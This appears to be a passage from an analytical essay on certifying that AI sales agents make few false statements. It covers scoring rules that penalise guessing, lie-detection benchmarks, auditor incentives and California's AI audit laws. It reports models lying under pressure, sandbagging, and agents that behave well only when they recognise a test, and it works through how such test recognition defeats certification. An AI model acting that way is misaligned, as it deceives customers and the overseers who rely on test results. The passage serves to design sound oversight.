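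Falsehoods that the judge misses are a worse problem because nobody reviews them. *MonperrusBench* (Monperrus, 2026) asked 29 models about the author's own life, where he could recognise errors himself, and then tested whether AI judges could find known false statements. The best judge had an F1 score of 0.93, which combines the share of falsehoods a judge catches with the share of its flags that are right. If both shares were 93%, the certifier would need about 3,220 statements instead of 2,995 to make up for the missed falsehoods. The increase is small, but a judge that knows little about hats could miss far more.

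A certifier should measure the judge's errors on the kind of statement it will be judging. Moon compared graders with carefully checked labels for short answers. An AI grader agreed with 97.1% of the labels, and a simple text-matching rule agreed with 83.8%. Even the AI grader's error rate of 2.9% was about thirty times the rate the certificate would allow the agent.

### Scoring that makes guessing unprofitable

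An agent can keep its rate of falsehoods low by hardly answering anything, so a certifier should also publish how often the agent answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) points out that most AI tests, by contrast, reward guessing, because they give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that doesn't know someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it, so it scores better on average by guessing. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

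Kalai and colleagues propose to make wrong answers cost points. If t is the confidence that a test demands, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A system with a chance c of being right can expect to score

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, which is positive only when c is greater than t. With t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. A system that is 60% sure can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, so it should say that it doesn't know. At 80% the expected score is 0.2, and it should answer. (The sample instructions in the 2025 paper give a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which Moon corrects to 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile for any system that was more than two thirds sure.)

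The right value of t depends on how much harm an error would do. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a peer-reviewed successor in *Nature*, notes that inventing the meaning of an acronym is less serious than overstating how much weight a lift can carry. It therefore recommends that testers state the scoring rule in each question. A certifier testing a hat shop's AI system might set t at 0.5 for questions about style and 0.95 for questions about sun protection.

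The *Nature* paper shows how much the choice of score can matter. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini gets slightly more answers right than GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini answers almost every question and is wrong more than three quarters of the time, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. A buyer who counted only right answers would choose the model that makes more false statements.

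Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple way of reducing errors on four frontier models. Each model answered a question twice, compared its answers, and abstained if they were inconsistent. This check lowered every model's score under ordinary grading but raised every score when the question stated that wrong answers would lose a point.

| Model | Ordinary grading, without check | Ordinary grading, with check | Stated 1-point penalty, without check | Stated 1-point penalty, with check |
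|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

With stated penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly often enough to avoid a negative score.

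Some developers and researchers have begun to score in this way. Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which uses a "net score" that subtracts a point for each error and so sets t at 0.5. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) lists two benchmarks that account for abstention in their scores, AA-Omniscience and FACTS, but objects that neither audits results for subgroups. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of products that look up documents before they answer, deducts 4 points per error, which corresponds to a t of 0.8. In *I-CALM* (2026), models read that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0.4 and an error loses 1 point, so answering gives a higher expected score than abstaining only above 70% confidence.

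Developers can also build the incentive directly into training, as in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026). That paper cautions that rewarding a model for accurately estimating its chance of being right doesn't make it able to do so, a limit that applies to all these scores. Human raters can also undercut the scores. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people whose ratings developers use in training often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one, so a developer could adopt the new scores and still train its model to guess confidently.

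The strongest evidence against relying on stated rules comes from Moon, who tested 12 versions of four small open models. With a stated threshold of 0.75, all 12 scored lower than they would have by never answering. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. The models responded to that wording but hardly at all to the number. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

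Moon then told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so that they only had to compare two numbers. Their decisions still barely changed with the threshold. Moon's models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the larger models in Kalai and colleagues' study did respond to the threshold, so the finding may not apply to the best systems. But it is still a reason for a certifier to test an agent at several thresholds before concluding that it is cautious for the right reasons.

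A developer can also use a filter, rather than the model, to decide whether to release an answer. Moon had each model estimate the probability that its answer was correct, adjusted that estimate using questions with known answers, and released the answer only if the adjusted estimate exceeded the threshold t. The filter released 46% of answers at a threshold of 0.5, 17% at 0.75 and 4% at 0.9. It did clearly better at 0.5 than instructing the model to answer or abstain, but its advantage was small or uncertain at the higher thresholds.

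### Telling lies from errors and inventions

A penalty for wrong answers applies equally to lies and mistakes, and the negligence test mostly does too. A certifier still has reason to measure lying separately, because an agent that lies under pressure may get much worse when the shop raises its sales target, while an agent's mistakes will probably be similar next month.

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes lies from errors. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a fact with a known answer. The model first gets a prompt that pressures it to state something false, perhaps while writing a press statement. In separate conversations, testers then ask it neutrally about the same fact three times, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the model's neutral answers are consistent, Ren and colleagues treat them as its belief. An AI judge extracts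 the answer from each reply, and a program compares the answers. A model that contradicts its belief under pressure has lied, while one whose belief is false has made an error.

Grok 2 lied in 63% of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6%, the lowest rate among the ten models in the main comparison. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs (rank correlation 0.87) but also to lie more (0.60). Some of the models that lied most would therefore have scored well on a general test of factual accuracy.

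Small differences in these scores mean little. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic ones in 86.4% of cases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was only 1.4 points ahead of Llama 3.1 405B. The models are also old. The 2026 results from *KnownLieBench* are a better guide to current systems, but only in customer service.

MASK leaves out lies of omission and questions on which people reasonably disagree. It counts an evasive reply as "not a lie", so a model can improve its honesty score by evading questions. Every example puts the model under pressure, so a 27% lying rate doesn't mean that 27% of its ordinary statements are lies. A certifier could use MASK to compare systems under pressure but would need a separate sample to test the 1 in 1,000 claim.

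*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) describes MASK's six kinds of prompt, two of which come close to what the hat shop's certifier needs. In one, private instructions give the model specific facts but also encourage it to tell the user something else. Testers don't need to ask the model what it believes, because the facts are in its instructions, just as the hat's test results are in the agent's files. The other checks whether a model defends a falsehood it has already told, which is what the promise about earlier mistakes covers.

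Later work has tested a wider range of behaviour. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) combined three of MASK's tasks with tests for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), sandbagging (deliberately performing badly) and faking good behaviour during an evaluation.

Other tests check whether models make things up. *PhantomBench* (2026) asks models about concepts that don't exist, so testers know that a confident description is false without researching the subject. Models behaved much the same on these questions as on questions about real but rare concepts. The hat shop's certifier could likewise ask the agent about a hat that nobody makes. That wouldn't measure errors about familiar products, which most of the agent's conversations are probably about. *MonperrusBench* uses real facts and a judge who knows them, but the facts all concern one person.

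### When the test questions differ from real ones

Suppose 1 in 5,000 of the agent's statements about popular hats is a negligent falsehood, compared with 1 in 50 about obscure hats. If 1% of the test statements are about obscure hats, the agent's overall rate on the test is about 1 in 2,500. If 10% of its statements in real conversations are about obscure hats, the same agent's rate there is about 1 in 460, more than twice the certified limit.

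Rare subjects are a likely weak point for language models. Kalai and colleagues showed mathematically that if 20% of the birthdays in a model's training text appear there only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after the initial stage of training. Later training and access to product files can reduce such errors, but a certifier can't assume that a good result on famous brands carries over to obscure ones. It could set a separate limit for each group of products, but it would then need about 3,000 statements for each group.

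Safeguards may not work on new kinds of questions either. Moon calibrated the external filter on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another with many obscure subjects. At a threshold of 0.75, the filter let through 29% of answers and scored worse than a policy of never answering. When calibrated on the second set and applied to the first, it was too cautious. A shop that adds sunscreen to its range should therefore expect to need a new test.

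Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter as much as a change of subject. Moon trained one model to abstain when it was unsure, and at a threshold of 0.75 the model answered only 1% of questions. When the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words, the model answered more than 93%. A shop could easily add such a request to shorten its agent's replies. The certificate therefore has to cover the agent with the shop's own instructions and settings, and the shop has to report any changes to them.

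Stating the scoring rule in the question creates a similar gap because, as Kalai and colleagues concede, real users seldom say how confident they want a system to be. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* leaves the rule out of its questions and applies the penalty afterwards, so it measures how products behave in ordinary use. A certifier needs this kind of result for the headline rate, but it can also use stated rules to test whether the agent becomes more careful when the stakes rise.

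The agent's own chats are the best source of test questions. Before launch, the certifier can instead use chats with the shop's human staff or an earlier agent. After a month, it can draw a random sample from the new log and recalculate the rate. The certifier should include customers who sound trusting and poorly informed, since an agent that lies selectively would target them.

### When a system recognises the test

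An agent that behaves well only when it thinks somebody is testing it can pass any number of checks. If a developer trains an agent to make sales to ordinary customers and to be accurate in test-like conversations, the agent may learn different habits for each without planning to deceive anyone.

If an agent recognises a fraction k of test conversations as tests and tells no falsehoods in them, its apparent falsehood rate is r × (1 − k), where r is its true rate. Consider an agent that tells real customers one negligent falsehood per 100 statements, ten times the limit. If it recognises 90% of the tests, its apparent rate is 1 in 1,000 and it has a 5% chance of passing the smaller test. If it recognises 99%, its apparent rate is 1 in 10,000 and its chance of passing is 74%. A larger sample doesn't help, because it only gives a more precise estimate of the apparent rate.

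Ren and colleagues tried to make the examples in MASK hard to recognise as tests. They avoided prompts written by AI, placeholder names such as "John Doe" and "ABC Company", and obviously fictional settings, all of which could suggest that no real person would be deceived. A certifier can go further by copying real chats, including their spelling mistakes and irrelevant remarks, and by keeping its questions secret. Ren and colleagues kept 500 examples private to check whether models had been tuned to the public ones.

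The certifier should also compare test results with results from live use. If the agent makes no negligent falsehoods in 3,000 test statements but 15 in a random sample of 3,000 from the log, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. The agent may have recognised the test, or the test questions may have been easier. To find out which, the certifier can replay the same questions in two forms, one resembling a test and the other an ordinary chat. Either explanation justifies withholding the certificate until the developer has fixed the problem.

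### When the shop runs a different system

A shop could submit a careful agent for testing and then deploy a less careful one that sells more. It could also change the agent's behavior unintentionally, for example by installing an update or switching to a cheaper way of running the same model. Moon found that running one model in 8-bit arithmetic, which saves memory, lowered its score by 0.024 on a scale where a perfect score is 1.

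To detect a switch, the certifier needs an exact record of what it tested. It can compute a fingerprint, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters even one character or number in a file. The fingerprint should cover the model, the numerical format, the shop's instructions and any filter that decides which answers to release.

Attestation can prove that a remote computer is running software with that fingerprint. As the software loads, a protected part of the server's hardware computes the fingerprint and signs it with a secret key that the shop can't extract. The chip maker vouches for the key. The certifier sends a new random number with each request, and the hardware includes it in the signed reply so that the shop can't reuse an old reply. If the fingerprint matches the record, the certified system is running on that machine.

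However, the shop might send its most trusting customers to a second machine. Signed statements partly solve this problem. The protected software signs each reply together with the time and the fingerprint, and the customer's browser or the sales platform checks the signature. A reply from the second machine would have no valid signature, and the platform could warn the customer that it came from an uncertified system. A signed reply also makes it harder for the shop to deny later that its agent made the claim about the hat, which raises the tracing part of p.

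None of this guarantees that a statement is true, and attestation covers only what went into the fingerprint. If the shop replaces the laboratory report in the product files with the manufacturer's brochure, the same certified agent may start to make false claims. Product files change too often for a fixed fingerprint, so the agent would have to record which version it read each time. The method also depends on the chip maker and the security of its hardware.

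Spot checks rely less on the hardware. The certifier's staff pose as customers, at times and from accounts that the shop can't predict. If the shop sends 5% of chats to another system at random, 59 undercover chats have a 95% chance of reaching it at least once. The staff still have to recognize the other system when they reach it. A missing signature would be enough, but otherwise they have to put the same questions to a stored copy of the certified agent and look for consistent differences in the answers. A shop that diverts only certain customers is harder to catch, so the staff should pose as the kinds of customer it would have most reason to mislead.

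If a check fails, the certifier needs a quick way to revoke the certificate. It could publish a list of revoked certificates, but platforms might not consult it. It is safer for certificates to expire after, say, 30 days unless the certifier renews them, because a shop that stops cooperating soon loses its certificate anyway.

Strict revocation is burdensome when an agent is updated often. If the shop corrects a false claim, the agent has a new fingerprint and no certificate, so the shop has a reason to leave the error in place. A certifier could issue a temporary certificate for small changes, rerun the old test questions automatically, and have people review only the answers that changed. It would then test the agent on a new random sample of questions before making the certificate permanent, since the old questions can't reveal errors on subjects they never covered.

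## Setting up and paying an independent certifier

The hat shop asks three certifiers for quotes, hires one, and can hire a different one next year. A certifier that fails the agent over its ultraviolet claim may lose the shop's business, and other shops may avoid a certifier that often fails agents. Certifiers therefore have a reason to pass agents even if nobody offers a bribe. AI testing already has this problem. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) notes that safety claims about AI systems still rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select.

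### Why a certifier may be vague or lenient

Even a certifier that never lies can gain by revealing little, as Lizzeri (1999) showed in *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries*. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that the value of AI sales agents to shops is spread evenly between $0 and $100, and that shops can't tell the agents apart. A monopoly certifier certifies every agent whose developer pays, and publishes only whether an agent is certified. If shops assume that an uncertified agent is worthless, a certified agent sells for $50, the average value, and an uncertified one sells for nothing. The certifier can therefore charge every developer almost $50.

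If the certifier published each agent's exact value instead, its most profitable fee would be $25. Developers of agents worth less than $50 would not seek certification, and their agents would sell for $25, the average value in that group. Only half the developers would pay, so the certifier would earn an average of $12.50 per developer, rather than $50.

This depends on buyers assuming that uncertified agents are of the lowest quality, which they don't do today. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers can lead them to reveal everything. But the certifiers in his model always follow the disclosure rule they announce, so none can sell a false certificate.

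Strausz (2005), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, drops that assumption. A certifier that takes a bribe risks its future income, so it stays honest only if that income is large enough. A simple version of the condition is

q × V > b

where q is the chance that somebody exposes the false certificate, V the future profit that the certifier would then lose, and b the bribe. The shop stands to make $400,000 from the hat claim, so it could offer nearly that much. If q is 10%, a certifier with less than about $4 million of future profit at stake would gain by accepting.

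Strausz concludes that honest certification needs high fees, possibly higher than an ordinary monopolist would charge, and that it favours a single large certifier. The two models therefore differ on competition, which can make certifiers more informative but also reduces the profits that give them a reason to stay honest. The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), its analysis of an early bill on AI certifiers, that certifiers competing for business would have an incentive to lower their standards.

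Reputation is also a weaker restraint than the inequality implies when clients choose the certifier. V is the certifier's profit from future clients, and a shop with something to hide prefers a lenient certifier. Strictness is profitable only if customers know which certificates are reliable and refuse to buy from shops that hold any other kind.

### Changing who hires the auditor in Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on auditor incentives comes from factory pollution. The Indian state of Gujarat required many polluting plants to have environmental audits, but each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test an alternative on 473 plants over two years. About half the plants kept the existing arrangement. For the rest,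 the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat the measurements at a random sample of plants.
- In the second year, they paid auditors more when their readings were close to the engineers' readings.

Under the existing arrangement, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. The plants they audited also cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

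Some auditors worked under both arrangements at the same time, at different factories. They reported more truthfully under the new one, so a lack of skill or equipment can't explain the false readings.

The experiment introduced the changes as a package, so it can't show how much each contributed, but they seem to depend on one another. Random assignment and central payment remove the fear of losing a client, but an auditor with a guaranteed fee might invent readings to save time. Repeat measurements make that risky. If they were the only change, though, the risk of being caught would have to outweigh whatever the auditor earns by pleasing the client.

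The same reasoning gives a rough size for the penalty on an AI certifier. Suppose that keeping the shop as a client is worth $20,000, and that another body repeats one test in ten and catches every false pass among them. If the certifier could lose the client by failing the agent, the penalty for falsely passing it must be more than $200,000 to deter the certifier. If somebody else assigns the clients, most of the $20,000 is no longer at stake, and a much smaller penalty is enough. Repeat tests are still needed under random assignment, because the shop could secretly pay the certifier.

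Repeat tests should work better for AI systems than for factories. A factory's emissions can change between two visits, which gives a dishonest auditor an excuse for a discrepancy. If the certifier keeps an exact copy of the agent and its files, a second team can ask it the same questions. The answers may vary slightly between runs, but a large difference in the failure rate would be hard to explain innocently.

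The bonus has to reward agreement with the second team, as it did in Gujarat, rather than the number of falsehoods found, because a certifier paid per falsehood would have a reason to count every loose phrase as a violation.

Random assignment also needs enough competent certifiers to choose from. Fathom, which sponsored SB 813, told the Senate committee in 2025 that probably only a handful of organisations had the expertise to qualify under the bill, and counted itself among them. With only three certifiers, a shop will soon be assigned the same one again, and each certifier will know who is likely to be checking its work. A public body could do the repeat tests itself, but it would need protection from political pressure.

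### When the seal attracted the wrong websites

Gujarat's audits were compulsory. Voluntary certificates have a further problem, because the companies that most want one may be those that deserve it least. *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications and Search Results* (Edelman, 2011) investigated this problem at TRUSTe, then the best-known issuer of privacy seals for websites, which charged the sites that displayed its seal. Edelman checked TRUSTe's certified sites against ratings from SiteAdvisor, a service that automatically downloaded programs from websites to look for spyware and signed up with new email addresses to see how much spam arrived.

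By those ratings, 5.4% of the TRUSTe-certified sites were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the other sites. The difference persisted when Edelman compared only complex commercial sites, so it didn't arise simply because personal home pages have no reason to buy a seal. Sites certified by BBBOnLine, a more selective programme, were slightly more trustworthy than average.

Edelman's explanation is that untrustworthy sites gain more from looking respectable, and that TRUSTe's checks were too weak to keep them out. The seal itself probably didn't make any site worse. The comparison is slightly unfair to TRUSTe, which certified privacy practices and never promised that a site's downloads were free of spyware. But visitors who saw a seal with "trust" in its name couldn't reasonably be expected to know that. A certificate for a "truthful" sales agent would similarly encourage people to assume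 it covers more than it does.

In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that between 2006 and 2013 TRUSTe had also skipped more than 1,000 of the annual recertifications of companies that it had promised to do. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000, or less than $200 per missed check, which might have been less than the checks would have cost.

### What happened when bond issuers began to pay

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. Investors used to pay for the ratings, but Moody's began charging borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard & Poor's made the switch. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher on average. After Standard & Poor's began charging them too, its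 ratings rose and the difference disappeared.

Competition from a third agency, Fitch, didn't correct the problem. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. This fits the Senate committee's worry better than Lizzeri's hope, at least in a market where borrowers choose the agency.

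Returning to payment by investors would be difficult because information is easy to copy. Once one customer has paid to learn whether the hat shop's agent lies, she can tell everybody else for free. A centrally collected levy on companies avoids this problem without letting each company choose its certifier. Anthropic suggested something similar for advanced AI in a framework quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Governments would fund evaluators or arrange a common pool, so that no evaluator depends on a particular developer.

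### Voluntary, compulsory and uninvited testing

A voluntary scheme is the easiest to start because it requires no new law. A shop with a truthful agent can use the certificate to distinguish itself, and the certifier can improve its methods before anybody is forced to rely on them. But a shop that lies about its products can stay out, and will lose little as long as customers don't mind the missing certificate.

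How much a missing certificate should worry customers depends on how many truthful agents have one. Suppose that 80% of agents are truthful enough to pass the test and the others never pass. If 10% of the truthful agents have certificates, 78% of the uncertified agents are still truthful, so a missing certificate is almost no evidence that an agent is untruthful. That share falls to 67% if half of the truthful agents have certificates, and to 17% if 95% do, which gives a customer good reason to avoid uncertified agents.

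So customers can learn something from a missing certificate only when the certificate is cheap enough for nearly all truthful sellers to get, hard enough for other sellers to get, and familiar enough that customers notice its absence. If the certificate is as lax as TRUSTe's was, its absence can even be a mildly good sign. An online marketplace could check for its customers and list uncertified agents last or refuse them, which would make certification nearly compulsory without a law.

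Cost can still keep good sellers from getting certified. Huang and colleagues' best checker cost $1.16 per claim, so checking 2,995 statements automatically would cost about $3,470, before any human review. That is a trivial expense for a large retailer but a significant one for someone who sells a few dozen hats a month. If customers took a missing certificate as evidence of dishonesty, honest sellers who couldn't afford one would lose business. The developer could pay for a shared test of the standard agent, so that each shop paid only to test its own instructions and product files.

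Compulsory certification reaches companies that would never volunteer. But since every legal product then has a certificate, the certificate carries little information unless the certifier publishes detailed results. Making an audit compulsory also doesn't make it accurate. The Gujarat plants that kept the old arrangement had compulsory audits too, and most of their violations never reached the regulator. A law that requires companies to hire an auditor but lets them choose which one would create the same arrangement that failed there.

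Outsiders can also test systems without anybody's consent, as SiteAdvisor did with websites. *KnownLieBench* compared 18 models without needing a company to apply for a certificate. Such testers have no client to please and can include the companies that avoid certifiers. They can also show when a certifier isn't doing its job, which is how Edelman discovered the problem with TRUSTe's seals.

But an uninvited tester sees only what a customer sees. It can show that the claim about the hat is false by sending the hat to a laboratory, but it can't find out whether the agent had the right test results on file, which may decide whether the falsehood was negligent. The shop might also block the tester's accounts or forbid testing in its terms of use. The tester also needs funding, and if the shop's competitors provide it, the tester has an incentive to be too harsh on the shop rather than too lenient.

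These methods can support one another. A sensible arrangement for sales agents might begin with voluntary certificates and a small public budget for uninvited tests of both certified and uncertified agents. If the uncertified agents did much worse, a legislature would have evidence for making certification compulsory. If the certified agents did no better, the legislature would know that the certifier needed fixing first.

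### Who may audit AI in California

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws on AI auditors. A law-firm summary published by Mondaq describes them as the first such framework in the United States. AB 1405 sets rules for anyone who conducts certain audits. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors called independent verification organisations (IVOs).

Neither law provides for certifying that an AI system's statements are true. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a "covered AI audit" assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor might check whether the hat shop has a procedure for reviewing its agent's advertising claims, if state law makes one necessary. The shop could pass even if its reviewers had missed a false claim that the agent was still making. An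 IVO has to show broader expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, and it could choose to count false statements among those risks, but SB 813 doesn't require it to test for them.

AB 1405 requires the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a public registry of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered audit without registering. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which carries the official digest of the law, the public will be able to report misconduct through the agency's website. The agency can investigate violations, remove an auditor from the registry and refer the case to the Attorney General.

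Executive Order N-9-26, which Newsom signed on 18 September, brings some of the work forward. The agency must publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027, eight months before the deadline in SB 813. The new registry date appears to be 1 December 2027, as given in Mondaq's list of deadlines, although its summary gives 1 May 2027 elsewhere. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) applies the May date only to the IVO criteria. It sets the December deadline for a separate section of the Government Code, which it identifies only by number but which matches the registry entry in Mondaq's list. The order doesn't change the date on which registration becomes compulsory.

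Under AB 1405, an auditor can't take a job if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It can't evaluate its own earlier work or assign anyone to the audit who had significant responsibility for the same subject at the client within the past 12 months. It must keep its reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, and it can't punish employees for specified kinds of whistleblowing. Licensed accountants in good standing can satisfy some of the requirements through their existing professional rules.

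The rule on auditors taking jobs with clients became weaker before the bill was enacted. The version described in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) barred an auditor from accepting employment with a client until 12 months after the audit. The enacted law, according to its digest, bans seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only while the auditor is participating in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the hat shop afterward could therefore still have a reason to judge its agent leniently.

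Under SB 813, an IVO may accept market-rate fees from the company it assesses, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for passing the agent, but the IVO still has an incentive to please the company because satisfied clients come back. Each IVO must also report every year on its methods and on changes to its funding that affect its independence, but it doesn't have to report how often its verdicts turned out to be wrong.

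The two laws ban some of the worst conflicts of interest but leave out the changes that the Gujarat experiment tested. Companies still choose their auditor and pay it directly, and SB 813 does not require anyone to repeat a sample of audits. The agency can suspend or terminate an IVO's designation for conflicts of interest, poor work or misrepresentation, but it may have trouble discovering these problems without repeat audits.

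### Proposals to let the state choose

State officials have since proposed going further. In his September order, Newsom asked the agency to recommend stronger AI safety laws, and the resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. According to the governor's press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

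Under the recommendations, California would license IVOs and revoke the licences of those that lost their independence or expertise, CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The state would also consider having its officials assign evaluations to auditors, instead of letting AI companies hire them. Rif Saurous, who works for the AI evaluation non-profit METR, had told a state Senate hearing that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies would keep working with them.

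Having the state assign auditors would remove much of that pressure, even if the companies still paid them. The plan seems to expect companies to pay, since it includes a surcharge on auditors' fees to fund public computing. It would also require IVOs to give regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, so a company could no longer keep a bad report to itself. None of this will become law unless the legislature approves it. The proposals are also mainly about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models, so they might never apply to an ordinary sales agent.

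### From a shield in court to one piece of evidence

Companies need some reward for getting a voluntary certificate, and SB 813 originally offered a very large one. In the March 2025 bill, certification was an affirmative defence. If a certified AI system injured somebody or damaged property, the company could avoid paying damages by proving the certification, even if the victim's claim was otherwise sound. The only exception was intentional misconduct. The certifiers, then called "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", would have been private bodies designated by the Attorney General.

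The Senate committee objected that a company could notice serious faults in a certified system, deploy it anyway and owe the victims nothing. Its example was a company that puts defective self-driving cars on the road and kills a pedestrian. The company might even avoid looking for faults, since knowing about them could help a victim prove intent. The certificate would have reduced F in the deterrence condition to almost zero for careless harm. It would also have made a lenient certifier extremely valuable, increasing b in Strausz's condition.

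The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, then agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would have assumed that the developer of a certified system had taken due care unless the victim rebutted this with evidence. The presumption covered only developers, whereas the original defence had also protected companies that deployed the system.

By June 2026 the bill had become a plan for a state commission to write AI safety standards, and the Assembly committee's summary of that version lists no advantage in court for audited companies. The enacted law also drops the commission. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action".

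Nobody yet knows how much weight a court will give the audit. According to the law-firm summary, the exact meaning is unclear, but judges may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. The wording refers to an audit that somebody performed, whether or not the company passed it. If the hat shop had ignored its auditor's warning about false product claims, the report might help the customer more than the shop. Failing to meet a standard identified under SB 813 doesn't by itself create liability.

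This reward is modest and perhaps too small to persuade many companies to pay for an audit, but it also gives them less reason to look for a lenient one. A court can ask how thorough the audit was, who chose the auditor and whether it examined the statement in dispute. Under the 2025 bill, those questions would hardly have mattered once the system was certified.

### What existing certificates cover

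California doesn't require any company to hire an IVO or undergo a covered audit. But Illinois's SB 315, which the legislature passed in 2026, requires companies that develop large foundation models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law. They also have to write and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

The auditor reports whether the developer substantially complied, explains any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The report must also disclose the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. State officials can read it, and the developer must publish a summary. These rules require more disclosure than SB 813 does, but the developer still hires the auditor. The audit covers compliance with rules about catastrophic risk, not whether a chatbot gives false answers.

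A bill in the Massachusetts Senate would require independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months, according to Ya Libnan's *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), a repost of an Axios article. Even these evaluations needn't cover truthfulness, since a model can pass a test of whether it helps people build weapons and still get ordinary facts wrong.

Commercial certificates vary in the same way. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, covers how a company manages AI, including who is responsible for it and how the company assesses risks. SOC 2 reports cover controls in areas such as data security. According to the Mondaq summary, companies may be able to reuse such audits under SB 813 if the audits meet the bill's requirements.

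AIUC-1 comes closer to testing for false outputs. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that arranges insurance for AI agents, introduced this standard in 2025. Its reliability requirements include safeguards against hallucinated answers and regular third-party testing for hallucinations. The link to insurance might also discourage leniency, because an insurer that accepts a bad agent may have to pay for the consequences.

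| Scheme | Compulsory? | Who hires the auditor | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered audit under AB 1405 | No | The company | Controls needed to comply with California law |
| IVO assessment under SB 813 | No | The company | Risks of an AI system, using the IVO's methods |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, for the largest developers | The developer | Compliance with the law on catastrophic risk |
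| ISO/IEC 42001 | No | The company | Management of AI within the company |
| AIUC-1 | No | The company | Safeguards and test results for an AI agent, including hallucinations |

An AIUC-1 certificate would give the hat shop's customers some evidence that outsiders had looked for invented answers, but it wouldn't guarantee that fewer than 1 in 1,000 statements are negligent falsehoods. A hallucination test that checks answers against the shop's own files would pass a false claim copied from the manufacturer's brochure.

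## Who is legally liable for false AI statements

If the hat shop's agent makes its false claim despite the testing, a court may have to decide whether anyone is liable. Most rulings so far concern a different kind of falsehood, in which an AI system told one person something false and damaging about another. The person described then sued for defamation or, in Germany, for violation of a similar right protecting reputation. These cases matter to the shop because any suit over a false statement raises many of the same questions: whose statement it was, whether a reader would take it as fact, how careful the speaker had to be, what harm followed, and what the court can order.

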